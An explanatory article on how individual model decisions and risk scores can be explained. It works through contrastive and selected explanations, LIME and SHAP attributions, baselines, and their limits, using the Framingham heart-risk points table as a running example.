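# Contrastive and selected explanations of individual model decisions and risk scores

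## What is a person asking when they ask why a model gave them this score?

Contrastive and selected explanations are two kinds of answer to the question of why a model gave a particular person a particular result. The question comes up wherever an organisation uses a model to assess people, such as when a clinic estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or a bank estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. Both the patient or applicant and the doctor or loan officer who has to act on the result ask why. "Because the model computed it" is true but doesn't help them. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science have tried to work out what people who ask this want to know and what a good answer would contain.

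A learned model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, using numbers derived from data on past cases. Learned models range from neural networks with billions of numbers to rules that fit on a sheet of paper. The inputs, such as age, blood pressure or whether the person smokes, are called features. A risk score is a number that a model gives a person to express how likely some outcome is. Clinics and banks often divide scores into categories such as "moderate" and "high", and the score at which the category or the decision changes is called the threshold.

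Explaining one output differs from explaining the whole model. An explanation of the whole model describes which features it uses and how far each one can move anyone's score, which is what a regulator or developer needs. A patient with a score of 30% wants to know why their own inputs produced that number, and an accurate description of the whole model may not tell them. Miller's (2018) review for computer scientists, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, covers research on how people explain things to each other and concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular facts. He adds that these explanations sometimes draw on general knowledge. This applies to scores too, since "you smoke" explains a heart-risk score only to someone who knows that the model raises the score for smoking.

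Explanations of a single output come in three common formats. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share of the output, measured relative to a baseline input or average. A contrastive explanation answers "why this output rather than that one?" and includes only what makes the difference between the two. A selected explanation gives only one or two of the relevant causes, chosen by some criterion.

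### The Framingham points table for men

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a town in Massachusetts since 1948. Researchers used its data to fit a model of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then turned the model into a points table for men and another for women, which a doctor can use without a computer. The doctor looks up the points for each feature, adds them, and finds the risk for that total in a separate list.

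Take a 57-year-old man who smokes and does not have diabetes. His total cholesterol is 210, and his HDL cholesterol, for which higher is better, is 47. His systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is 145, and he takes no medicine for it.

| Feature | His value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 57 | 10 |
| Smoking | yes | 4 |
| Total cholesterol | 210 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure, untreated | 145 | 2 |
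| HDL cholesterol | 47 | 0 |
| Diabetes | no | 0 |
| Total | | 18 |

Eighteen points mean a risk above 30%. The category "high" begins at 15 points, and 14 points mean a risk of 18.4%.

For this man, the right-hand column is already a feature attribution, with zero points as its baseline. For most learned models, someone has to compute each feature's share of the score, and the result depends on the baseline. A contrastive explanation might be "You are in the high category rather than below it because you smoke. Without those 4 points you would have 14, and a risk of 18.4%." A selected explanation might be "mainly your age", or "your age and your smoking".

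These answers are all true of the same man and the same 18 points, but they differ sharply. Age supplies more than half of the total in the attribution and is missing from the contrastive answer. The answers differ because they respond to different questions that the man could have meant when he asked "why?"

### Fact and foil

Philosophers discussed this problem long before there were risk scores to explain. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton purportedly replied that banks were where the money is. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

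The philosopher of science Peter Lipton supplied the vocabulary and the best-known rule. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends a causal model of explanation, in which explaining something means giving its causes. But everything has many causes, and most of them don't interest the person asking. Asking "why P rather than Q?" narrows down which causes are relevant. P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. Under Lipton's difference condition, which Miller quotes in full, the answer must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning something that helped cause P and had no counterpart in the events that led to not-Q.

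One of Lipton's recurring examples compares Smith, who has contracted paresis, a brain disease that can follow syphilis, with Jones, who has not. In *Making a Difference*, a later restatement, Lipton answers that Smith rather than Jones has paresis because only Smith had untreated syphilis. If Jones had also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why he fell ill and Jones did not. A cause can therefore stop explaining an outcome when the comparison changes, even though it is still a cause. The same is true of a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but explaining why India starved when other countries with the same drought did not requires a further fact, such as the government's not having built up reserves.

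As with the drought, whether the man's age explains his score depends on whom he compares himself with. It explains none of the difference between his score and that of a healthy man who is also 57, but it may explain all of the difference between his score and his much younger brother's.

Lipton arrived at his condition by criticizing a rival proposal from David Lewis. Lewis had proposed that one explains why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. On this account, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, because that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. The test fails to require an actual difference between the two cases,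 such as an invitation from Monash and none from Oxford.

Lipton lists several questions that the difference condition leaves open, and two of them bear directly on scores. First, there is seldom only one causal difference between fact and foil, and several differences may push the same way or against each other. The man of 57 differs in many respects from any man with a moderate score. Second, the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, whereas a patient who asks why his own score is high rather than moderate is asking about a single case.

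Lipton remarks that we would really like to compare a case with itself, by asking what would have been different about Smith if he had not had paresis. Nobody can observe that, so we compare him with Jones instead. With a points table, we can make this comparison directly. The doctor crosses out the 4 points for smoking, leaves everything else as it was, and reads off 18.4%. We learn exactly how the score would change, but nothing new about the man's arteries.

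People seldom state the foil. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the speaker may mean rather than leave it closed, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. People usually guess the foil from language and tone. A program that prints a letter to the patient has no tone to interpret, so its designers must ask the patient for the foil or assume one. They could use "why P rather than not-P?", but Miller, following Lipton, warns that a full answer to that question amounts to listing all the causes of P. A score with a single threshold makes this somewhat easier, because "not high" then means specifically fewer than 15 points.

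### What psychologists know, and about whom

Miller's review is the main reason computer scientists took up these ideas. He surveyed more than 250 publications, presented a selection of them, and drew out four findings that he believed most artificial intelligence researchers did not know. First, people explain why one event happened rather than another, called the foil. Second, explanations are selected. Hardly anyone expects the complete cause of an event, and people are good at picking one or two causes from a very long list, though certain biases affect their choice. Third, referring to causes works better than referring to probabilities. Fourth, explanation is social, and explainers fit it to what they believe the other person believes.

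Miller's finding about probabilities concerns the reason given for a risk score, so it is not an objection to telling a patient that his risk is 30%. According to the review, people find a statistical generalisation such as "Most men with readings like yours are at high risk" unsatisfying as an explanation unless they also hear what causes the pattern. The social finding gives the doctor a reason to leave out the patient's age, since the patient already knows it. But that reason is weaker than it looks, because the patient may not know that his age adds 10 of the 18 points.

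The evidence behind the review comes overwhelmingly from studies of people explaining things to each other or judging what caused everyday events. In one experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two colliding balls, one of which then went through a gate or missed it. They tracked the participants' eyes while they worked out what would have happened without the collision, and the eyes followed the path the ball would have taken. This is good evidence that people think about what would have happened when they judge causes, but the experiment didn't involve software. Miller applies the findings to machines by borrowing an argument from de Graaf and Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them as from humans. That is plausible for a robot that talks, but less obvious for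 a table of points on a doctor's desk.

People do ask software contrastive questions. Miller reports a series of user studies by Lim and Dey on context-aware applications, which adapt to the user's situation, and "why not?" was among the questions people commonly asked. Whether a contrastive answer helps people understand a score is a separate question that only experiments with scores can settle.

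Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a hidden foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose scheme Miller reproduces, distinguish a plain question ("why does this thing have property P?") from three contrastive ones, which compare P with another property the thing might have had, the thing with another thing, or the thing with itself at another time. They hold that people ask the plain question out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. A patient who expected to be told she was healthy and got "high" is surely surprised. A medical student who wants to know how the table works may well be asking the plain question, and for her the full list of points is the better answer.

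### Ruben's objection

A more basic doubt is whether contrastive explanation is a separate kind of explanation. If ordinary theories can already handle "why P rather than Q?", no new rule is needed. The crudest version of this view, from Dennis Temple, reads the question as "why P and not Q?", which is answered by explaining P and explaining the absence of Q. David-Hillel Ruben had a subtler version. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* summarises it as the view that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P happened and why P's happening "eclipsed" Q, or roughly, kept Q from happening. Both parts are ordinary explanations of ordinary facts, so the contrast needs no special treatment.

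Lipton, in a reply that Shan endorses, returns to the two patients. One man's paresis did not protect the other, so both could have had it. There was no eclipsing to explain, yet the contrastive question makes sense and has a good answer.

That reply is enough for a comparison between two people, but not for the man of 57 who asks why he himself is "high" rather than "moderate", because one man cannot be in both categories at once. Lipton has a different argument for exclusive alternatives, directed at accounts like Temple's. Suppose Johnson won a race held at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly in thin air, without explaining why he beat Williams, who is as good at altitude as he is. Johnson's victory excluded a victory by either rival. If that exclusion were enough to explain the contrast, whatever explained why he beat Christie would also explain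 why he beat Williams.

The points table has the same structure. Suppose a clinic adds a category "low" for men with 10 points or fewer. Smoking explains why the man is high rather than moderate. It cannot by itself explain why he is high rather than low, since without the 4 points for smoking he still has 14. That explanation needs something more, for instance the 2 points for cholesterol and the 2 for blood pressure, which together with smoking make up the 8 points between 18 and 10. His being "high" rules out both other categories in the same way, yet the explanations differ. A defender of Ruben could try to include the difference in the account of the eclipsing, but that account would then depend on the foil again.

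Christopher Hitchcock offers a more successful way to reduce contrastive explanation to ordinary explanation. He assumes that either P or Q was going to happen, and then explains P in the ordinary way. Shan finds this the most promising reduction but doubts that the result is non-contrastive, because the foil, Q, has only moved from the question into the background assumptions.

This seems to be a draw. An ordinary theory of explanation can handle contrastive questions if someone specifies the foil. Under either theory, a person writing an explanation of a score first needs to find out what the foil is.

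### One case or two

Lipton's condition is a rule for human judgement, which Miller turned into a formal definition using structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and an equation for each variable whose value depends on others. The points table is easy to write in this form because the inputs determine the points, the points determine the total, and the total determines the category.

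Miller adopts Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if the outcome would not have occurred had the event been different while certain other variables kept their values, and if the event contains no superfluous part. The man's smoking meets all three conditions. He smokes and his category is "high". Changing smoking to "no" and holding the rest fixed lowers his total to 14. Smoking is a single variable, so it has no superfluous part.

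A contrastive cause is a pair of events, written

$$\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$$

where $X$ is a feature or a group of features, $x$ its real value and $y$ another value. The pair explains the fact P against the foil Q under these conditions:

1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false in the real situation.
3. In some changed situation that the model allows, $X = y$ is at least part of a cause of Q.
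4. The two halves have no event in common. This is Lipton's difference condition.
5. $X$ is as large as it can be while meeting the other conditions.

Miller's example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small creatures using a table of features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. The program labels anything that matches no row "unknown". Each of the bee's features is a cause of the output "bee", because changing any one of them would change the output. But if someone asks why the picture was labelled a bee rather than a fly, only the stinger and the wings are relevant, since the fly shares the other features. Someone who knew only the number of wings could still answer that question correctly, though they could not fully explain the output "bee".

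It follows from condition 3 that if no input could have produced the foil, there is no difference to cite. Miller says the right response is to explain this to the person. If a model never gives anyone a risk of zero, a patient who asks why his risk is not zero should hear that, not a list of his risk factors.

Like smoking, age meets the definition, because a sufficiently younger man with the same habits and readings would also score below 15. The formal account does not determine which contrastive cause to mention, so that is a matter of selection.

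All this concerns a question about one case, "why P rather than Q?", where the foil, Q, is hypothetical. Miller calls this a counterfactual question. He distinguishes it from a bi-factual question, "why P here but Q there?", which compares two cases that both occurred. Following Petri Ylikoski, he calls the second outcome in a bi-factual question a surrogate, because it stands in for what might have happened.

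For example, the man of 57 could ask, "Why is my risk high when my brother's is moderate?" If the brother has the same readings and also smokes but is much younger, the answer is age. If he has the same readings and is the same age but has never smoked, the answer is smoking. The definition for two cases is the simpler of the two because the brother supplies the comparison, so nobody has to search for a hypothetical input. But real brothers differ in several ways, and the answer has to include every difference that affects the score.

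The two cases can also be the same man at different times or under different models. If his clinic replaced its table between two visits, his category may have changed even though he has not, and the correct explanation cites the new table. Miller's general definition covers this situation because it allows the equations themselves to differ between the two cases. It also covers a person who expected two results to differ and wants to know why they are the same.

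Some users want such comparisons. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which some clinicians using a diagnostic system in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. When he wrote, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed this kind of question.

For both questions, the causes in these definitions are causes of the model's output, which need not be causes of what it predicts. As Miller points out, having eight legs does not make a real animal a spider. Its genes do that and also give it the legs, while the legs only make the program print "spider". Similarly, the table's 4 points for smoking explain the score but don't show that smoking damages the heart. Doctors know that from other evidence, and a model could also give points for a feature that harms nobody.

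### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A contrastive explanation addresses why the model gave one outcome, the fact, rather than another, the foil. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the real one, for which the model would have given the foil. For the 57-year-old man, it could be a complete second patient, also 57, who doesn't smoke, has cholesterol of 210, blood pressure of 145, HDL of 47 and no diabetes, and scores 14 points. The contrastive explanation, "you smoke", states only the difference between the two patients.

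Miller complains that most programs that answer "why not?" questions stop at the changed input and don't explicitly use the difference between it and the original. He grants that the missing step may be trivial algorithmically. It is certainly trivial with six features, but a reader who has to find the difference between two lists of two hundred features might not find it so.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the two ideas nearly coincide. Miller proves that if exactly one of P and Q must hold, the actual causes of P under that assumption involve exactly the same features as the contrastive causes of P rather than Q. If the only alternative to "high" is "not high", any change that removes the fact also produces the foil. The theorem also formalizes Hitchcock's proposal, with "either P or Q" as the assumption. The two ideas still differ in what a patient would be told, which is a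 changed input in one case and a difference in the other.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, a counterfactual cause of the actual outcome can fail to explain why it occurred rather than a particular alternative. If Miller's bee had five legs instead of six, the program would print "unknown", not "fly". The number of legs is therefore a counterfactual cause of "bee", but it doesn't help answer "why a bee rather than a fly?" Similarly, at the clinic with three categories, removing smoking from the 57-year-old man's record moves him out of "high" but not into "low". A program that looks for any change of category would stop there and report smoking, which would not answer his question if he had asked why he was not "low".

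A score in points has many more than three outcomes. Suppose the man accepts his category and asks why he has 18 points rather than 16. His smoking explains more than the difference, because without it he would have 14. His cholesterol and blood pressure each add 2 points, so either one alone explains the difference exactly.

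## What do feature attributions say about a score, and compared with what?

The Framingham points can serve as a feature attribution because the model is a sum, but most learned models aren't sums. In a neural network, high blood pressure may raise a patient's predicted risk only if she is also over 60, and then no single number in the network is blood pressure's share of the score. Getting an attribution from such a model requires running it on altered inputs, measuring how the output changes, and reducing those changes to one number per feature. Two methods from the 2010s, LIME and SHAP, established this approach.

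### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only to feed the model inputs and read its outputs, without access to its internals.

Suppose a clinic has the Framingham model only as a sealed program that returns a man's total points. LIME would explain the 57-year-old's 18 points in four steps:

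1. Turn each feature into a switch. "On" means the man's own value, and "off" means a replacement value, here one worth zero points.
2. Switch features off at random, many times over, and record the program's total for each altered patient.
3. Give each altered patient a weight that falls with his distance from the real one, so that a patient with one feature switched off counts for more than a patient with four.
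4. Pick a small number of features, $K$, and fit a linear model to the recorded totals, with one coefficient for each feature.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the program, $x$ the real patient, $z$ an altered patient, $z'$ the positions of his switches and $g$ the linear model. $D$ measures the distance between the two patients, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off.

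The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. For the points table they are 10, 4, 2 and 2, since a linear model can reproduce a sum exactly. With $K = 2$, only age and smoking would remain, so the explanation would also be selected. If the model is not a sum, $g$ approximates it only near the patient.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME on models that used at most ten features for any one input, so they knew which features counted. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME picks out the right features, but the test didn't cover the sizes of the coefficients. Ribeiro and his co-authors also admit that if a model curves sharply even close to the patient, no linear model will describe it well. They suggest measuring the linear model's fit and showing the user the result.

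### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME leaves several settings to the user, such as the distance measure and how the weights fall off with distance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) offers a principled way to choose them, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members.

The problem it solves is that a member's contribution may depend on who else is already there. The man's smoking adds 4 points whatever his other readings are. But in percentages, those 4 points raise the risk from 1.6% to 3.3% for a man with no other points, and from 18.4% to more than 30% for a man who already has 14. The Shapley rule is to add the features in every possible order, note what each one adds when its turn comes, and take the average:

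$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before feature $i$.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for 1,100. If the higher bidder comes first, he adds 1,100 to the price and the lower bidder adds nothing. If the lower bidder comes first, he adds 900 and the higher bidder adds the remaining 200. Averaged over both orders, the higher bidder adds 650 and the lower bidder 450, which sum to the price.

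Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties. First, the baseline output and the attributions sum to the model's output for the patient. Second, a feature missing from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution doesn't fall. They named these values SHAP. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if its weights are set by a particular formula, which gave them a practical way to estimate the values for any model.

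Estimates are usually necessary because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Letzgus and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at about 15 or 20 inputs for most problems. A less obvious difficulty is defining a feature's absence, since few models can run when an input such as blood pressure is missing. SHAP handles this by averaging the model's output over the values that other patients have for that feature.

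SHAP is still widely used. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, name it as one of the two most common methods. The other is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. They list uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. Attributions for pictures are usually shown as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its attribution. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tested ten current methods of making these maps.

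### The baseline is an unstated foil

If a model adds up points for each feature, a feature's Shapley value is the man's points for that feature minus the baseline's. The value therefore depends on who the baseline is.

| Feature | Against a man with 0 points on every item | Against a non-smoker of 57 (11 points) | Against a smoker of 42 (11 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Smoking | 4 | 4 | 0 |
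| Total cholesterol | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 18 | 7 | 7 |

The non-smoker has a cholesterol of 170 and a blood pressure of 125. The man of 42 has the same cholesterol as our patient and a blood pressure of 125. All of them have an HDL of 47 and no diabetes.

The first column of numbers implicitly compares the patient with a man who has zero points on every item. That man is between 30 and 34, doesn't smoke, and has cholesterol below 160. "Mainly your age" therefore answers the question "Why is my score so much higher than a healthy man's in his early thirties?", which a patient of 57 is unlikely to be asking. When he is compared with the non-smoker of his own age, his age gets zero, as Lipton's difference condition would require.

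The foil is harder to see if the baseline is an average over a clinic's patients. For the same man and the same model, age would get an attribution close to zero at a clinic where most men are in their late fifties, but nearly 10 at a student health service.

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) noted that LIME leaves a question open: "the contribution compared to what?" For a word in a document, it makes sense to compare with the word's absence. But a loan model can only assess people who have a valid salary, so someone has to choose which salary to compare with. For pictures, the choice can mislead. Comparing a picture with plain grey makes its grey pixels appear to have no effect, and comparing it with a blurred copy makes it seem that the model ignores colour.

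Letzgus and colleagues argue that when the output is a number, the person asking should name the reference value as part of the question. A yes-or-no decision already has a reference, the threshold, but a price or a risk doesn't, and many methods implicitly use zero. If the seller in the auction would have refused any bid below 1,000, she would ask why the price was 1,100 rather than 1,000. The higher bidder then gets credit for all of the extra 100, and the other bidder, who got credit for 450 when the reference was zero, gets none. Letzgus and colleagues also want attributions to keep the unit of the output, so that the shares are amounts of money or, in our case, points.

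One study varied the reference age when explaining a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face counted towards the estimate when the reference was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes counted when it was 80. The comparison with 80 is more informative because almost any feature of an old face distinguishes it from a child's.

However, a reference value alone doesn't determine the attributions, because many different patients can have the same score. The last two columns of the table both use a reference value of 11 points, or a risk of 11.2%, but give different attributions for age, smoking and cholesterol. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest averaging over several inputs with the same reference value, which is less arbitrary but takes more computation. For a patient, naming a comparison person seems simpler.

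The choice of output also matters. Suppose the man asks about his category rather than his points. Starting from the non-smoker of 57, smoking alone brings the total to 15, which is "high", whereas cholesterol and blood pressure together bring it only to 14. The Shapley rule then gives smoking all of the credit and every other feature zero, which matches the contrastive answer from the worked example, "because you smoke". An attribution can therefore agree with a contrastive explanation if its designers choose the output and the baseline to match the question.

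### Are local approximations explanations at all?

Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize methods like LIME more generally. These methods replace a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly over a small range, as scientists have long done with nature. Newtonian physics is wrong about very small and very large things, but engineers rely on it because they know where it fails. Such approximations are useful to people who know their limits, but to anyone else they are incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. On this view, LIME gives people material from which they must construct their own explanations.

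Lundberg and Lee wouldn't dispute the description, since they begin by proposing to treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. But the complaint doesn't apply to every attribution. The numbers in the points table are the model's own terms, not approximations. Exact Shapley values are an intermediate case. They sum to the right total for this patient, so they aren't a rough fit to his score, but they don't show how the model would treat someone slightly different.

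The objection is strongest when features interact. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt Miller's example of classifying small creatures. Suppose an observer believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. The belief could be said to depend wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both. With a winged, six-legged insect as the baseline, the Shapley rule gives each feature half the credit. That division is fair, but it hides the important fact that neither feature is enough without the other.

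They propose that explainers state the range over which an approximation holds and the reason for choosing that range. Few letters to patients would have room for this. The objection matters much less for developers, who can test the range themselves.

### What an attribution implies about changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, it is not safe to draw two conclusions that people tend to draw from attributions. The first is that if blood pressure has a large positive share, lowering blood pressure should lower the risk. The second is that if a feature has a share of zero, changing it should do nothing.

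Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls as a feature increases slightly from the patient's value. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's guaranteed rates of being right when the one or the other hypothesis is true, whichever model in the class she faces. The result is

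$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule for reading attributions detects every falling model at least 80% of the time, it also labels some rising models as falling about 80% of the time, so in the worst case it is little or no better than a coin toss.

The proof keeps the model fixed around the patient and changes it elsewhere. Because the attributions must sum to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score, changes far from the patient alter his attribution, and if the model is flexible enough, they can give it any value. For example, a model might assign high risk to both very thin and very heavy people. Compared with an average baseline, a very thin patient then gets a positive attribution for weight, even though gaining weight would lower her risk.

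Shares of zero mislead in the same way. The man's HDL of 47 gets zero against all three baselines in the table above because they have the same HDL as he does. Yet an HDL of 60 or more would take 2 points off his total. Anyone can look this up in the points table, but a neural network has no such table. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study whose researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

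The theorem is about the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks they had trained on eight standard datasets. The task was to tell from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responded to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

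A better reply is that attributions correctly divide up a difference from a baseline and were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. This defends the mathematics, but it also means that a patient who wants to know what to change has received the answer to a different question. The theorem also has limits, since most methods get linear models right. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly with the feature changed.

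*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attribution to groups of features instead. For a patient, this might mean one number for "blood pressure and its treatment" rather than two that make little sense separately.

### Recourse and robustness

Recourse means steps that a person could take to get a different decision. An attribution can be a poor guide to recourse because the feature with the largest share may be one the person can't change, as with age in the man's 18 points. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, found a more fundamental obstacle that remains even when the person can change every feature.

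They ask two things of an attribution. First, whenever a satisfactory result is within the distance the person can move, the attribution should point in a direction that leads there. Second, it should be robust, so that a tiny change in the input never changes it abruptly. They prove that, for any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can do both.

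Their example suggests why. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out enough from the background, which it measures by the squared difference in brightness. If the face is much lighter than the background, but not quite light enough, the useful advice is to lighten it. If the face is somewhat darker than the background, the useful advice may be to darken it. In a series of pictures that runs gradually from one case to the other, the advice must at some point either switch abruptly or pass through "change nothing", which doesn't help someone whose picture the website has rejected.

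The same proof covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the changed input and the original is also a list of numbers, one per feature. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one format to the other. It rules out a single recommendation that is always both helpful and stable. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving several attributions at once, or restricting the model, for example to a linear one. The first is easy with the points table, since a doctor can tell the man that he can reach 14 points either by not smoking or by getting his cholesterol below 160 and, without medicine, his blood pressure below 130.

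### Irrelevant features with a large share

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They describe classifiers for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are.

The points table can show the same thing. The man has 3 points more than he needs for "high". His age, smoking and blood pressure belong to every sufficient set, because letting any one of them vary could lower his score by at least 4 points. Cholesterol and HDL could each lower it by 2, so either may vary, but not both. The two sufficient sets are therefore age, smoking and blood pressure with either cholesterol or HDL. Diabetes belongs to neither set, because he doesn't have it and so already gets the fewest points possible for that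 factor.

If the baseline is instead the same 57-year-old non-smoker with diabetes, who scores 14 points, the man's attributions become smoking 4, blood pressure 2, cholesterol 1, diabetes −3 and age 0. Diabetes now has the second-largest attribution in absolute value even though it is irrelevant to his being "high", while age gets 0 even though nothing guarantees "high" without it.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. The man's score is lower than that of a diabetic of the same age because he doesn't have diabetes, and his age makes no difference. The attribution is correct for that comparison. It would be wrong only if taken to show what guarantees a high score, which is how a reader who takes "important" to mean "decisive" will read it.

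In *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026) report a related case from this table. A 70-year-old man with diabetes has 26 points, including 4 for cholesterol and 3 each for blood pressure and diabetes. Their program finds that age, blood pressure and diabetes suffice for "high", and it leaves out cholesterol. They conclude that the features with the most points aren't always the most important. The conclusion is right, but the example is weaker support than it seems, because age, cholesterol and diabetes would also suffice, given that he is a man. Those three add up to 21 points, and the other features can subtract at most 4. The program removes features one at a time as long as the category stays certain, so the set it reports can depend on the order of removal.

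*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses a measure that needs no baseline. A feature's formal feature attribution is the proportion of all sufficient sets that contain it. For the man of 57, it would be 1 for age, smoking and blood pressure, one half for cholesterol and HDL, and 0 for diabetes. The measure gives age and blood pressure the same value even though age supplies five times as many points. It also gives equal weight to every combination of values that the table allows, including combinations that no clinic will ever see.

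### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can give different numbers for the same output. Here are four answers to why the 57-year-old is "high". The output is 1 for "high" and 0 otherwise, and the methods that need a baseline use the man with zero points on every item.

| Method | Age | Smoking | Cholesterol | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
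| Linear fit to all 16 combinations, equally weighted | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Reset one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient (effect of a tiny change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every case. The gradient is zero throughout because a tiny change in any reading leaves the man in the same row of the table. Resetting one feature at a time misses cholesterol and blood pressure because he would still be "high" without either one, though not without both. The first two methods differ only in how much weight they give to each combination. Mittelstadt and colleagues also attribute the differences between LIME, SHAP and an earlier method, DeepLIFT, to weighting, and say that none of the weightings is better a priori. Lundberg and Lee would disagree because only Shapley values have their three properties, but that is a reason to prefer Shapley values only for someone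 who wants those properties.

The same method can also give different attributions for the same score. LIME draws its altered patients at random, so two runs may differ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their procedure fairly robust to this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warns users not to overlook them. SHAP's attributions depend on how the program fills in absent features. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, it should use values typical of patients like this one, but to save computation it often ignores the connections between features. If older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, age gets some of the points for blood pressure under the definition but not under the shortcut.

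Tests of accuracy could in principle settle which method to trust, but Elisha and colleagues point out that most tests for saliency maps measure only how far the score for the predicted class falls when the tester blanks out the highlighted pixels. Such tests can check an answer to "why a husky?" but not to "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", which requires a method to attribute the difference between two classes. A patient's "why high rather than moderate?" is also a question about a difference, so a good result on the usual tests would be little evidence that a method answers it correctly.

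### Attributions as a tool for auditing

Despite most of these objections, developers can use attributions to look for signs that a model relies on something it shouldn't. If an attribution misleads them, they lose only the time it takes to check.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell "Christianity" from "Atheism" in newsgroup posts. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate, a weakness that the test on held-out posts had not revealed.

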